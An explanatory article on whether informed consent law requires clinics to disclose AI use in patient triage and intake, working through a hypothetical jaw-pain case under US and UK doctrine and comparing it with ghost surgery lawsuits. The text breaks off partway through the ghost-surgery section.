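# Informed consent when AI conducts patient triage and intake

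## Triage, intake and the ways AI takes part in them

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and where they should receive it. Intake comes just before triage, when someone collects the patient's complaint, symptoms and medical history. Nurses, doctors and receptionists have long done both jobs by talking to people. Clinics, hospitals and telephone lines now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. The AI may ask the patient questions, suggest how urgent the case is, or book the appointment.

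Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary agreement, given after the clinician has explained what matters to the choice. It is much more familiar from surgery, where a patient signs a form after discussing the risks, than from triage. A clinic that uses AI for triage has to ask whether it must tell patients, whether they must also agree, how much it must explain, and what the consequences are if it doesn't tell them. The answers depend partly on what the software does and who makes the decision, both of which vary widely between systems.

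### From first contact to first decision

A patient enters care by describing her complaint in her own words. She then answers follow-up questions about when it started, what else she has noticed, which illnesses she has had and what medicines she takes. Clinicians call these answers the history. The person doing triage uses the complaint and the history to set an urgency level, which guides the next step. That might be an ambulance, a same-day appointment, a routine visit or advice to rest at home.

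Triage determines the level, timing and pathway of care but does not establish a diagnosis, as Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Triage in Primary Care*. Diagnoses still matter, because a nurse who marks a complaint as urgent has usually considered which dangerous illnesses could be causing it.

Triage is most formal in emergency departments. In the United States, 94 percent of them use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four decision points. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention gets level 1, and a patient in a high-risk situation gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the visit will take. According to a student summary from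 TTUHSC, a Texas health sciences university, several resources mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs for hidden danger in patients who seemed less urgent. The index puts patients in order but, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, sets no time limit for a doctor to see them.

Triage is looser in general practice. At Wilmslow Health Centre in England, a case study in the BMA's *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023), patients fill in an online form, or telephone and have a member of staff fill it in for them. The on-call doctor reads each form and rates it red (an appointment in the same session), amber (one to two weeks) or green (the next routine slot), and the patient then receives a booking link. A doctor makes the decision, though the patient may deal only with a screen. Monthly online requests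 to English practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to figures cited by Alamoudi and colleagues, which gives practices a strong reason to automate the reading of these forms.

Under-triage assigns a patient a lower urgency than the illness requires, and over-triage assigns a higher one. Designers can reduce one by accepting more of the other. When information is limited, NHS 111, the advice service of England's National Health Service (NHS), may as a precaution direct patients to a higher level of care than they need, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation of AI at first contact with the NHS.

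### The kinds of system

Software can be used at almost any point on this route. Alamoudi and colleagues summarise research at 14 British practices that identified seven possible uses for AI, including follow-up questions that adapt to the patient's answers, priority ranking of requests, and automatic booking. Most of the systems patients now meet fall into four kinds.

Symptom checkers question patients directly and give advice, often with no clinician involved. Older ones follow fixed rules that people wrote in advance. NHS 111, for example, takes patients through a structured, largely linear set of questions, either online or by telephone with a human call handler, and then tells them where to go. The rules mostly determine the decision, although call handlers and clinicians still take part in some cases.

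Whether a purely rule-based symptom checker counts as AI depends on the definition. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, counts systems that learn patterns from data and leaves out long-standing tools that assign points using criteria fixed by experts. A purely rule-based checker is not AI under that definition. Patients could hardly tell from the questions which kind of system they were using, and many newer products combine learned models with fixed clinical rules.

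Some triage software estimates a patient's risk and recommends a triage level to the nurse. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied one such tool that three US emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. It uses information the nurse would record anyway: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. From these it estimates the probability of critical care (which here includes death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose a level from 3 to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language. In nine Shanghai emergency departments, similar software takes vital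 signs from the hospital's records and recommends one of four categories (*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*).

The patient sees a nurse taking her blood pressure. The nurse decides the triage level and may override the recommended one. After the three US departments introduced the software, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the whole increase, but a shift of that size suggests that the recommendations changed many of the nurses' decisions.

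Chat agents take the patient's history themselves. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies Swedish clinics where patients describe their symptoms in an automated chat, and each answer shapes the next question. The software is a Bayesian network, a statistical model that revises the probability of each possible illness as information comes in. When the chat ends, staff receive a report with the symptoms, an urgency level and possible diagnoses, and they remain responsible for what happens next. However, clinicians start from what the chat collected, and one professional told the interviewers that some patients don't properly answer questions they think are irrelevant. Any symptom they leave out of the chat will also be missing from the report.

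Voice agents do the same work by telephone. In *When AI picks up*, Orzechowski (2025) announced an agent from the company Infermedica that gathers symptoms from callers before a nurse takes over and, by the vendor's own figure, saves up to four minutes a call. Some agents place the calls. One at UC San Diego Health phones patients before bowel and stomach procedures and identifies those who need a nurse to follow up. Patients may not know that the voice is synthetic. A nurse normally makes the clinical decision, but the agent often determines which calls reach a nurse. At Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, for example, the agent collects intake data and filters out non-clinical requests, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*. An agent that wrongly files a call as administrative has under-triaged the caller, even if its job is not described as triage.

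### Autonomous and AI-assisted triage

In AI-assisted triage, the AI gathers information or suggests an urgency level, and a clinician decides. In autonomous triage, the AI's urgency decision takes effect before a clinician reviews it. A doctor usually sees the patient eventually, but by then the software has already determined how long she waited. The distinction doesn't depend on how advanced the software is. A rule-based checker that sends people home is autonomous, even though it is much simpler than a language model that only assists a nurse by drafting summaries.

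Shaw and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that final decisions in AI-enabled triage remain subject to human review, and that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS. The claim about human review is less well supported than the other. *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*, from the NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that promotes new products in the health service, describes Rapid Health's Smart Triage. With it, more than a million patients can now describe their symptoms in the NHS App, be triaged instantly, and book directly from an average of 61 open slots. Elsewhere the NHS Innovation Accelerator calls the product "fully autonomous" and says it runs without manual intervention from practice staff or clinicians.

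That language is promotional, but some evidence supports it. An evaluation of Smart Triage reported by Management in Practice, a trade publication, found that the system allocated 91 percent of appointments with no staff or clinical intervention. A rival product, according to GP Triage's *Service Definition* (2026), also decides automatically how urgent a request is and where it should go, and can book the visit. Autonomous triage is therefore already in routine use for a small minority of patients in England.

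### Notice, consent and permission to use data

A clinic that introduces any of these systems may ask patients for something or tell them something, and these acts are easy to confuse.

Notice means telling patients that AI is used, without asking for their agreement. For example, a line at the top of a chat window might say that an automated assistant will ask some questions. The patient doesn't have to acknowledge it.

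Informed consent is a decision by a patient who knows what matters to the choice, is capable of making it, and is free to refuse. Patients cannot agree to an arrangement they have never heard of, so consent requires notice, but notice alone is not enough. When a patient reads the notice in the chat window and keeps typing, it is hard to say whether she has agreed to anything, particularly if the clinic offers no other way to seek care.

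Permission to record or process data covers matters such as whether the clinic may record a call, send the transcript to a software company, or keep it afterwards. The question comes up most often with ambient scribes, programs that record a visit and draft the clinical note. This permission does not cover who judges the patient's urgency, and a caller who stays on the line after hearing that it is recorded has not been told whether a person or a program will decide when she sees a doctor.

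A patient can be told about AI, consent to care, or authorize the use of her data without doing the other two. She may sign a general form agreeing to examination and treatment that never mentions AI. She may tick a privacy box that allows a company to process her answers without being told that the same company's software will rank them. Researchers tend to keep these steps separate. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients received an information sheet, signed a consent form, and gave a separate authorization under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, before using AMIE, an experimental Google chat agent that takes a history ahead of a visit. An ordinary clinic is more likely to combine these steps into one screen with one button, if it includes them at all.

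### The jaw-pain case

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to test. A 58-year-old woman contacts her clinic because her jaw aches and she is unusually tired. She does not mention chest pain. She suspects a bad tooth and a week of poor sleep, and she may be right.

She may also be having a heart attack. Go Red for Women, the American Heart Association's campaign on women's heart disease, lists jaw pain and extreme fatigue among the symptoms for which women should call 911 immediately. Its *Symptoms of a Heart Attack* adds that women often dismiss such symptoms as flu or stress. Leslie Cho, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, estimates that up to 70 percent of women having a heart attack feel chest pressure or tightness and that 30 percent have atypical symptoms. A patient can therefore easily understate this complaint, and a questionnaire that looks only for the words "chest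 pain" would miss it.

The clinic uses AI in one of three ways, and in none of them has it told her so.

In variant 1, a chat agent on the clinic's website takes her history, asking about the pain, her other symptoms and her past illnesses, and sends a summary to a nurse. Without speaking to her, the nurse reads the summary and decides how soon she needs care and where. This is AI-assisted triage on the Swedish pattern.

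In variant 2, the patient telephones and a nurse handles the whole call. As the nurse types, software calculates a risk score and shows a suggested urgency level on the nurse's screen. The patient cannot see the score and the nurse does not mention it. The nurse decides how urgent the case is and may override the suggestion. This is also AI-assisted triage. It uses the emergency department's risk score, but nobody can measure the patient's blood pressure or oxygen over the telephone, so the score is based on less information.

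In variant 3, she uses the same kind of chat as in variant 1, but no summary goes to a nurse. The agent itself assigns a low urgency and books her a visit in four days. No human reviews the decision before it takes effect, so this is autonomous triage. If her heart is the cause, it is also dangerous under-triage. The English products show that this arrangement is realistic. Users of Smart Triage typically pick a slot three to seven days ahead, but that figure covers patients with all kinds of complaints and is not evidence that the product would mishandle hers.

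Variants 1 and 3 are almost the same experience for the patient. She answers some questions in a chat window and is then told what happens next. She cannot see that a nurse read her answers in only one of them. After variant 2, she would most likely say that she had spoken to a nurse and that no computer was involved.

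## Whether informed consent law covers triage and history-taking

The clinic in the jaw-pain case has told its patient nothing about the software. This may violate informed consent law, depending on what the law requires doctors to disclose and whether it applies this early in a patient's care. Courts developed the law mostly in cases about operations.

### What a patient has to prove

American courts began to hold doctors liable for not explaining the risks and benefits of treatment only in the early 1960s. The claim grew out of battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission, and courts now treat it as a kind of negligence. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen, was the first detailed study of how the claim applies to AI. It describes four things a patient must prove: that the doctor failed to disclose a specific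 risk that the law required her to disclose, that the risk occurred, that the patient or a prudent person in her position would have chosen differently if she had known, and that no exception, such as an emergency, excused the doctor from disclosing it.

The first element is already a problem for the jaw-pain patient, because the clinic hid its use of a tool from her, and a tool is not a risk. She would have to argue instead that the clinic should have warned her that the software might wrongly rate her case as minor. The emergency exception is less of an obstacle. It protects doctors who have no time to ask for consent, and a clinic that has time to ask a patient a page of questions also has time to tell her that software will read her answers.

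US states use two main standards for what a doctor must disclose. About half use the physician-based standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court adopted in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). It requires the disclosures that "a reasonable medical practitioner would make under the same or similar circumstances". The others use the patient-based standard, whose leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In that case, a surgeon operated on a young man for back pain without telling him that the surgery might paralyse him. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reasoned that a patient's right to decide is worth little without enough information to decide intelligently, so the patient's needs must set the limits of the duty to disclose. Under this standard, a doctor must disclose material risks, meaning those to which a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance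 in deciding whether to go ahead.

The two standards can give different answers on the same facts. If hardly any clinic tells callers about its triage software, a clinic in a physician-based state can cite that custom in its defence. That custom would not decide the case in a patient-based state, though Cohen warns that the distinction blurs in practice and that courts have left materiality vague.

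The United Kingdom moved from one standard to the other in 2015, when the Supreme Court decided *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Until then, its courts had largely followed the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what she did. Mrs Montgomery was small and diabetic, and she faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, which her obstetrician did not mention. Medical evidence supported not telling her, on the ground that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a Caesarean. The baby suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen, and the court held that the obstetrician should have warned her.

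Under *Montgomery*, doctors must take reasonable care that patients know the material risks of any recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. *Canterbury* has no equivalent of the particular-patient test. *Ten years on* (Mulheron, 2026), a review of about 100 later cases, finds that judges regularly conflate the two tests.

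### How far the doctrine reaches

Some US states require informed consent only for surgery or other invasive procedures. Cohen cites the 1997 Pennsylvania decision *Morgan v. MacPhail* as an example. In those states, the jaw-pain patient has no informed consent claim in any of the three variants, however large the AI's role.

Elsewhere the obstacle is how courts have usually applied the doctrine. Cohen notes that the reported cases often concern surgery or other physical interventions and seldom concern diagnosis. The legal tests also tend to focus on procedures. South Dakota's supreme court, for instance, defined material information by its importance to a patient who must "accept or reject a recommended medical procedure", and at intake nobody has recommended one yet.

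A looser wording of the doctrine would help the patient. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) describes it as covering what is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a health care service, which a telephone triage line surely is. Cohen also sees some room beyond surgery. He imagines a patient who goes to a renowned diagnostician but is unknowingly diagnosed by a junior colleague. In a state that doesn't limit the doctrine to surgery, he thinks, that patient might have a claim. But he worries that the example seems persuasive only because readers suspect the junior doctor of doing a worse job, which would be ordinary malpractice.

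Gerke and Simon (2025) encounter the same problem with ambient scribes. Consent law typically covers a procedure or a treatment, and software that records a visit is probably neither. Intake software is similar in that it collects what the patient says, but it also chooses the questions.

British law creates a similar barrier in a different way. Mulheron places the *Montgomery* duty in the "consultation phase" between diagnosis and treatment. Complaints about diagnosis still fall under *Bolam*, and triage comes before diagnosis. Even within the consultation phase, doctors keep control over which options they offer. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a man of 39 entered hospital with chest pains. A cardiologist thought that his symptoms and test results did not fit pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and sent him home. He died of it four days after his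 admission. His family argued that the cardiologist should have offered him anti-inflammatory drugs. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because deciding which treatments are reasonable is a matter of clinical judgement, governed by the professional test. By the same reasoning, a nurse who thinks a four-day wait is suitable need not offer a same-day visit if a responsible body of opinion would agree with her.

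One English case gives some support for applying informed consent law to triage and history-taking. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, notes that *Gallardo v Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust* required the care team to inform the patient at all stages of care. However, that dispute was about what doctors should have told a patient after his treatment, and nobody has yet extended the ruling to a patient's first phone call.

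### Whether a place in the queue is the patient's decision

A more basic objection is that triage gives the patient nothing to consent to. Consent is permission to do something to a person, but in triage a nurse ranks the patient against everyone else who is waiting. Emergency departments don't ask patients to agree to their urgency levels, and the queue would stop working if patients could refuse low-priority places. On this view, the clinic took no decision away from the jaw-pain patient, because patients don't choose their own urgency levels.

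A patient offered an appointment in four days still has to decide whether to wait, try another clinic, go to an emergency department or call an ambulance, and the urgency level is probably her best evidence about which is sensible. The clinic has in effect advised her that waiting is safe. Consent law can apply to such advice. Cohen describes the consent duty as extending to a proposal not to treat, and the standard list of disclosures includes the risks and benefits of taking no action. For someone who may be having a heart attack, an appointment in four days is a proposal to take no action until then.

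This reply works better for her than for a patient already on a trolley in the only hospital for miles, who has no real choice to make. It also proves less about AI than it may seem to, because the clinic could meet a duty of this kind without mentioning software, by telling her that jaw pain with unusual tiredness can come from the heart and that she should call 911. The software matters to her choice only if it makes a wrong urgency level more likely, or if she would have relied less on the advice if she had known that it didn't come from a nurse.

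### Cohen's argument that AI is one more input

If a court does apply the doctrine to triage, the next obstacle is an argument that Cohen developed for treatment advice. In his example, a doctor recommends surgery over monitoring to a man with prostate cancer. She doesn't tell him that she relied on an AI system that analysed his age, his tumour and the rest of his record.

The argument is that a doctor's recommendation already draws on half-remembered lectures, the habits of colleagues from residency, journal articles, and the outcomes of recent patients. No court expects a doctor to recite all this, and most patients would find it odd if one did. An AI recommendation, on this view, is another input of the same kind. Not disclosing it therefore breaches no duty under the physician-based standard, because reasonable doctors do not list their inputs. It probably breaches none under the patient-based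 standard either, since a court that considers a journal article immaterial would have to explain why software is different.

Cohen acknowledges that the physician-based standard has a gap when a technology is new, because there is no settled practice to consult. He suspects that few doctors mention the computer aids they already use. Mello and colleagues note that doctors do not usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or rule-based risk classifiers with patients, even though these affect treatment. If courts take those tools as the model for AI, the customary practice would be not to disclose it.

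The argument then depends on whether an AI recommendation resembles a journal article. Cohen tests this with a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, which any reasonable patient would want to know about. He argues that an AI system is not equivalent to the 8-Ball merely because the doctor cannot explain how it works. Doctors recommended aspirin without being able to explain how it works, but they had good evidence that it did, and there is no such evidence for the 8-Ball. The test is therefore whether the doctor has sound reason to trust the tool, such as clinical trials or a regulator's review. This test is demanding for a triage product, because evidence that it sorts most callers well may not show how well it sorts callers with unusual symptoms.

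Cohen tentatively concludes that on the general question "the skeptics probably win the day". Five years later, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, took much the same view in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She points to the shortage of case law and thinks current doctrine does not necessarily impose a duty to disclose AI in most cases, though both she and Cohen allow for exceptions.

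### Cohen's exceptions

If a patient asks whether the doctor relied on AI and the doctor falsely says no, Cohen thinks she has a good basis for a claim, by analogy with doctors who lie about their experience. The analogy is not secure, because at least one court refused a consent claim from a patient who had asked about her surgeon's experience and received a misleading answer. The court suggested that she sue for fraud. This exception also does little for patients who have no reason to ask, such as the caller in variant 2, who is talking to a nurse and would never think to ask about a score on the nurse's screen.

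Another possible exception covers opaque systems, whose reasoning the doctor cannot follow. The aspirin argument weakens it considerably, because if a track record is enough to justify a drug, it should be enough to justify an algorithm. The exception would then require doctors to disclose only opaque systems that nobody has properly tested.

Cohen finds the case for disclosure stronger where the AI dominates the decision. The more automatically a doctor adopts its recommendation, the more it replaces her rather than informing her like something she has read. Her patients are then more like those who agreed to one surgeon and unknowingly got another. He guesses that patients would care most about AI where the decision is important and the clinician follows the software automatically.

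The remaining exception covers AI that a hospital adopts to save money, and it rests on *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). A doctor removed John Moore's spleen without disclosing his plan to develop a cell line from its white blood cells. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests unrelated to the patient's health, whether research or financial, that may affect his judgement. The court reasoned that a doctor weighs benefits and risks to the patient, and that an outside interest might lead him to order a procedure that does the patient little good. A reasonable patient would want to know about that possibility, so it is material.

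AI has no such interest of its own, and doctors usually use it because they think it will help the patient. Cohen therefore limits the comparison to cases with a different motive, such as when a hospital installs a system to cut costs after a study shows that care stays the same or gets slightly worse. He compares these with lawsuits over managed care, in which insurers gave doctors financial incentives to provide less care. A Minnesota appeals court wrote in 1997 that hiding a kickback scheme "presents a classic informed consent issue", but few courts adopted this view, and Cohen concedes that this line of cases never fully developed.

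Triage software is an obvious candidate for this exception because vendors sell it partly on the nurse time it saves, but saving time is a weak basis for a claim. Nurses who spend less time on each call can answer more calls, which benefits patients, and *Moore* concerned a doctor's private project rather than a clinic's staffing budget. The comparison is much closer if cost affects the sorting itself. A clinic that set its software to offer fewer urgent appointments because they are expensive would be letting an outside interest influence its judgement about each patient, which is what troubled the court in *Moore*.

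### When the software questions the patient

The input argument assumes a doctor who gathers the facts, reasons about them and makes a recommendation, with AI in the background. Variant 2 fits this almost perfectly, because the nurse hears the patient's own words and the risk score is one more thing for her to consider.

In variant 1, the nurse gets the patient's account through the chat agent's summary. Most inputs help a clinician interpret what a patient has said, whereas this one determines what the clinician hears. A nurse can disagree with a risk score but not with the omission of a symptom the agent never asked about. However, paper questionnaires have had the same defect for decades, and courts have not treated them as matters for informed consent. The difference between a form and a chat agent is one of degree: the agent picks each question based on the last answer, so its mistakes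 are harder to see afterwards.

Variant 3 involves no clinician's reasoning for the AI to inform, so the argument doesn't apply. Cohen raises this situation on the Petrie-Flom Center podcast *Dr. AI Will See You Now*. He takes comfort that in many cases the physician "is still in command and can catch mistakes", then asks what clinicians owe patients as the automated process becomes more central to the judgement. In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues argue that patients often need not hear about AI, but that clinicians must seek specific consent where it makes decisions rather than just supporting them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, also recommends that clinicians inform patients whenever a chatbot deals with them directly, as in variant 1. According to the same review, the EU's AI Act has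 required disclosure since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care. These duties come from legislation, not from the court-made doctrine that Cohen analyses.

The failure of the input argument doesn't create a duty either. The clinic loses one defence, but the patient must still show that it hid a material risk. Pruski stresses this for the UK, where the *Montgomery* test concerns risks, and a dislike of AI is not a risk. He doubts that an operation would count as a different treatment if a robot performed it as safely as a human surgeon. He thinks data protection law, which is separate from the law of consent to treatment, gives a stronger basis for telling patients about fully automated decisions.

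There may still be a risk to disclose. Mulheron raises the possibility that an algorithm relies on data that do not suit the patient, a risk the doctor could not remove by taking more care. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained on data from a single New York hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its drug recommendations leaned towards American prescribing, whereas Taiwanese patients regularly receive lower doses to limit side effects. English courts have not yet decided whether doctors must disclose this kind of risk. The jaw-pain patient could argue that she faced it if the agent had learned mostly from heart patients who reported chest pain.

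### How courts treated earlier innovations

*Legal implications of AI standard of care integration on patients' informed consent* (2025), by Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht, and Ronan Cahill of the UCD School of Medicine in Dublin, draws lessons from lawsuits about consent to the use, or the availability, of new surgical technologies. Surgery has been through several periods in which some hospitals had a new technique and others did not, and Duffourc and Cahill apply that history to the years in which AI is entering practice but is not yet standard. They treat AI as a new technique, which courts have dealt with many times, and so avoid Cohen's difficulty of choosing between a journal article and a substitute surgeon as the model for AI.

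*Mills v Oxford University Hospitals*, which Mulheron discusses, shows how a court can reason about a new technique. A neurosurgeon removed a brain tumour through a small opening using an endoscope. He had no direct line of sight and damaged a blood vessel he could not see. The patient won, partly because the technique was new and still evolving, so a reasonable patient would attach significance to its risks. Another reason was that most neurosurgeons then used an open operation that would have avoided the unseen damage.

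Two American cases that Cohen cites involved unfamiliar equipment. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut court thought a reasonable patient would want to know that her dentist was unfamiliar with the equipment and that the office was not ready to open. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a Utah hospital moved a badly injured child between floors on a ventilator it had only for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed, and the child died shortly afterwards. The court held that a hospital that authorises unfamiliar equipment has its own duty to obtain informed consent.

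*Nguyen* is an outlier, but it addresses a problem that autonomous triage makes worse. Courts have generally placed the duty of informed consent on the physician, not the institution. In variant 3, no physician or nurse has been involved with the patient by the time she gets her appointment, so under the usual rule it isn't clear that anyone owed her a disclosure. A duty like the one in *Nguyen* would fall on the clinic, which chose the software and switched it on.

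If novelty is what makes a risk material, the duty to disclose should shrink as a tool builds up a record. A clinic in its first month with a chat agent would have more to explain than one with five years of results. That suits the surgical cases, but it would leave patients with no claim to be told about AI once it became ordinary. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, prefer to build on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient work through a choice together. That is hard to picture in variant 3, where the patient has nobody to share the decision with. *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent*, a 2024 book on British and American law, discusses a more direct remedy, an informed consent statute written for AI.

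### The jaw-pain case under both standards

Suppose the patient does have a heart attack during the wait, and her state's consent law covers more than surgery.

Variant 2 gives her the weakest claim. Under the physician-based standard, the clinic can show that nurses and doctors do not usually mention risk calculators. Under the patient-based standard, it can point out that the score was one input to the judgement of a nurse who had spoken to her. Her best evidence would be that nurses at this clinic accept the software's suggestion almost every time, which would bring her case within the exception for AI that dominates the decision.

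Variant 1 is a closer case. In a state with a physician-based standard, the clinic would call doctors to testify that they don't explain how their intake forms work, and it would probably win. A court applying a patient-based standard would ask whether a reasonable person would attach significance to learning that a nurse would see only a summary written by software. She might well, since knowing that might lead her to telephone instead, or at least to repeat the symptom that worried her most. If the clinic offered a call with a nurse as an alternative, *Mills* suggests that any extra risk in the chat would be easier to call material.

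In variant 3 the physician-based standard gives no clear answer, because too few practices sort patients this way for their habits to amount to a custom. Doctors who run such systems would presumably testify for the clinic. The patient-based standard favours the patient more than in the other two variants. She was deciding whether to wait four days, and a reasonable person would very likely give some weight to the fact that no clinician had looked at her answers.

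She would still have to show how large the risk was. British cases suggest what courts expect, if a British court would apply *Montgomery* to triage at all. Mulheron finds that a grave injury is never enough by itself to make a risk material. A risk of one in 100,000 was not material, a risk in single-digit percentages very likely is, and judges have disagreed about one in 1,000. The particular patient also matters, so if her record showed an existing condition that made a heart attack more likely, the clinic ought to have known that a mistake was more dangerous for her than for most people who use the chat. Her claim would then depend on how often the software gives a low urgency level to patients like her who turn out to be seriously ill, and on whether the clinic had ever checked.

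## Ghost surgery cases and the undisclosed substitute

Cohen compares patients whose doctors automatically follow AI with patients who undergo ghost surgery, in which someone the patient did not agree to performs all or part of an operation without the patient's knowledge. Madeline Brown writes in a 2024 article for the University of Cincinnati Law Review that the term once described general practitioners who let patients believe they had operated when a travelling surgeon had done the work. Today it usually means that a surgeon has booked two operations at once or has left the work to a resident, a doctor still in training.

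The ghost surgery cases offer a response to the argument that AI is one more input, because they concern a substitute who does the clinician's job instead of helping her do it.

### Perna, Grabowski and Hurley

In May 1977, Thomas Perna entered a New Jersey hospital for tests. Michael Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, advised surgery for kidney stones, and Perna signed a form authorising Pirozzi and unnamed assistants to operate. Pirozzi belonged to a group of doctors who shared their patients and decided just before each operation who would do it. The group honoured requests for a particular surgeon, and Perna testified that he had asked for Pirozzi, but there was no evidence that he knew how the group worked. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues did the operation on a day when Pirozzi was off duty, and neither knew that the form named only Pirozzi. Perna learned of the substitution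 about three weeks later, when complications sent him back to the hospital.

In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), Perna said he had agreed to surgery by Pirozzi, but two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated instead. During the trial, the jury asked whether a patient could win if he had agreed to one doctor and another had operated competently. It then found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded evidence. It said that if Perna's account was true, the two colleagues had committed battery, and Pirozzi, who took no part in the operation, had breached his duty of care by not operating himself. The court saw no difference between an operation by the wrong surgeon and one by the right surgeon on the wrong part of the body.

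Edward Grabowski injured his back in a fall on ice in January 1989. His surgeon, Matthew Quigley, said he would operate. On the morning of the surgery, an anaesthetist put Grabowski to sleep at 8:15, while Quigley was in another county. Hospital staff began paging Quigley at 8:35 and were still phoning his office at 9:15. Quigley later wrote that the choice was between waking the patient to explain and having another surgeon start. A colleague, Joseph Maroon, asked Julian Bailes to begin, and Bailes started at 10:20. Quigley arrived at 11:25, and the operation ended at 12:30. Grabowski was left with a foot that dragged when he walked, and he learned about the switch only when he read his records.

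The trial judge dismissed the case against the three doctors because Grabowski had no expert witness. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania revived most of it. The court ruled that a jury should decide whether Grabowski had agreed to anyone but Quigley, and that this required no medical expert. His claim that the surgeons had operated carelessly did require one, so it failed. The court also let him sue Maroon, who had taken no part in the surgery but had told Bailes to start. The doctors appealed, but in *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1998), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court dismissed the appeal without deciding it, which left the 1996 ruling in place.

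Dana Hurley's case involved an assistant who was not a doctor. In 2010 her gynaecologist, Mary Kirk, removed her uterus by keyhole surgery with the help of Art Bowen, a surgical technician and licensed practical nurse. Bowen cut and cauterised tissue on the right side while Kirk held the uterus under tension, and the two swapped roles for the left. One of them perforated the ureter, the tube that runs from the kidney to the bladder. Kirk denied that Bowen had done it, although Bowen admitted it in his first written answers in the lawsuit. The consent form allowed Kirk to choose assistants, but the section for naming anyone who would perform significant surgical tasks was blank.

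In 2017 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the patient in *Hurley v. Kirk*, holding that a doctor must tell the patient who will perform significant portions of a procedure. A jury still had to decide how much Bowen had done, how qualified he was, and whether a hidden increase in risk had caused the injury.

### Battery and informed consent

The New Jersey and Pennsylvania courts discussed battery and the Oklahoma court discussed informed consent, largely because the patients had agreed to different things. Perna had agreed to kidney surgery by Pirozzi and, on his account, by no other surgeon. He did not claim that anyone had hidden the risks or that more facts would have made him refuse the surgery. The court therefore saw an operation without consent, not one with poorly informed consent. Hurley had agreed to surgery by Kirk, who was present and did much of it. She complained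 that Kirk had left out something she needed to know to decide, and a failure to disclose is a form of negligence.

Whether ghost surgery is treated as battery or as a failure of informed consent also depends on state law. In *Montgomery v. Bazaz-Sehgal*, which is unrelated to the British *Montgomery* case, Pennsylvania's supreme court reaffirmed that every consent claim in that state is a kind of battery. Cohen suspects that a court hearing Perna's facts today might treat them as a plain informed consent claim. In *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002), however, New Jersey's supreme court confirmed that ghost surgery is battery, but held that patients who got the surgeon and the operation they had agreed to could bring only informed consent claims.

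The label matters because a patient who sues for battery has less to prove. Battery protects a person's right to decide who touches her body, and an unauthorised touching violates that right even if it does her good. Perna could therefore recover a token sum, called nominal damages, without any injury. He could also recover for injuries that the operation caused, even if the surgeons had been careful, and for his distress at learning who had operated. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has held that the doctor need not have meant any harm, according to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's *Use caution when asking for a jury instruction*. Drawing on Thomas Lundmark's *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (1996), Brown adds that the substitute's greater experience is no defence.

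An informed consent claim, by contrast, fails unless the undisclosed risk injured the patient. Brown also notes that courts sometimes reject battery claims over a substitute surgeon because the patient agreed to be operated on.

### Full and partial substitution

In *Perna*, Pirozzi did none of the surgery. Hospitals more often split the work. In overlapping surgery, a surgeon finishes the critical part of one operation and moves to the next while a qualified colleague closes up. In concurrent surgery, the surgeon is responsible for the critical parts of two operations at the same time. This practice caused a scandal when the *Boston Globe* reported on it at Massachusetts General Hospital, because one surgeon cannot do both critical parts at once.

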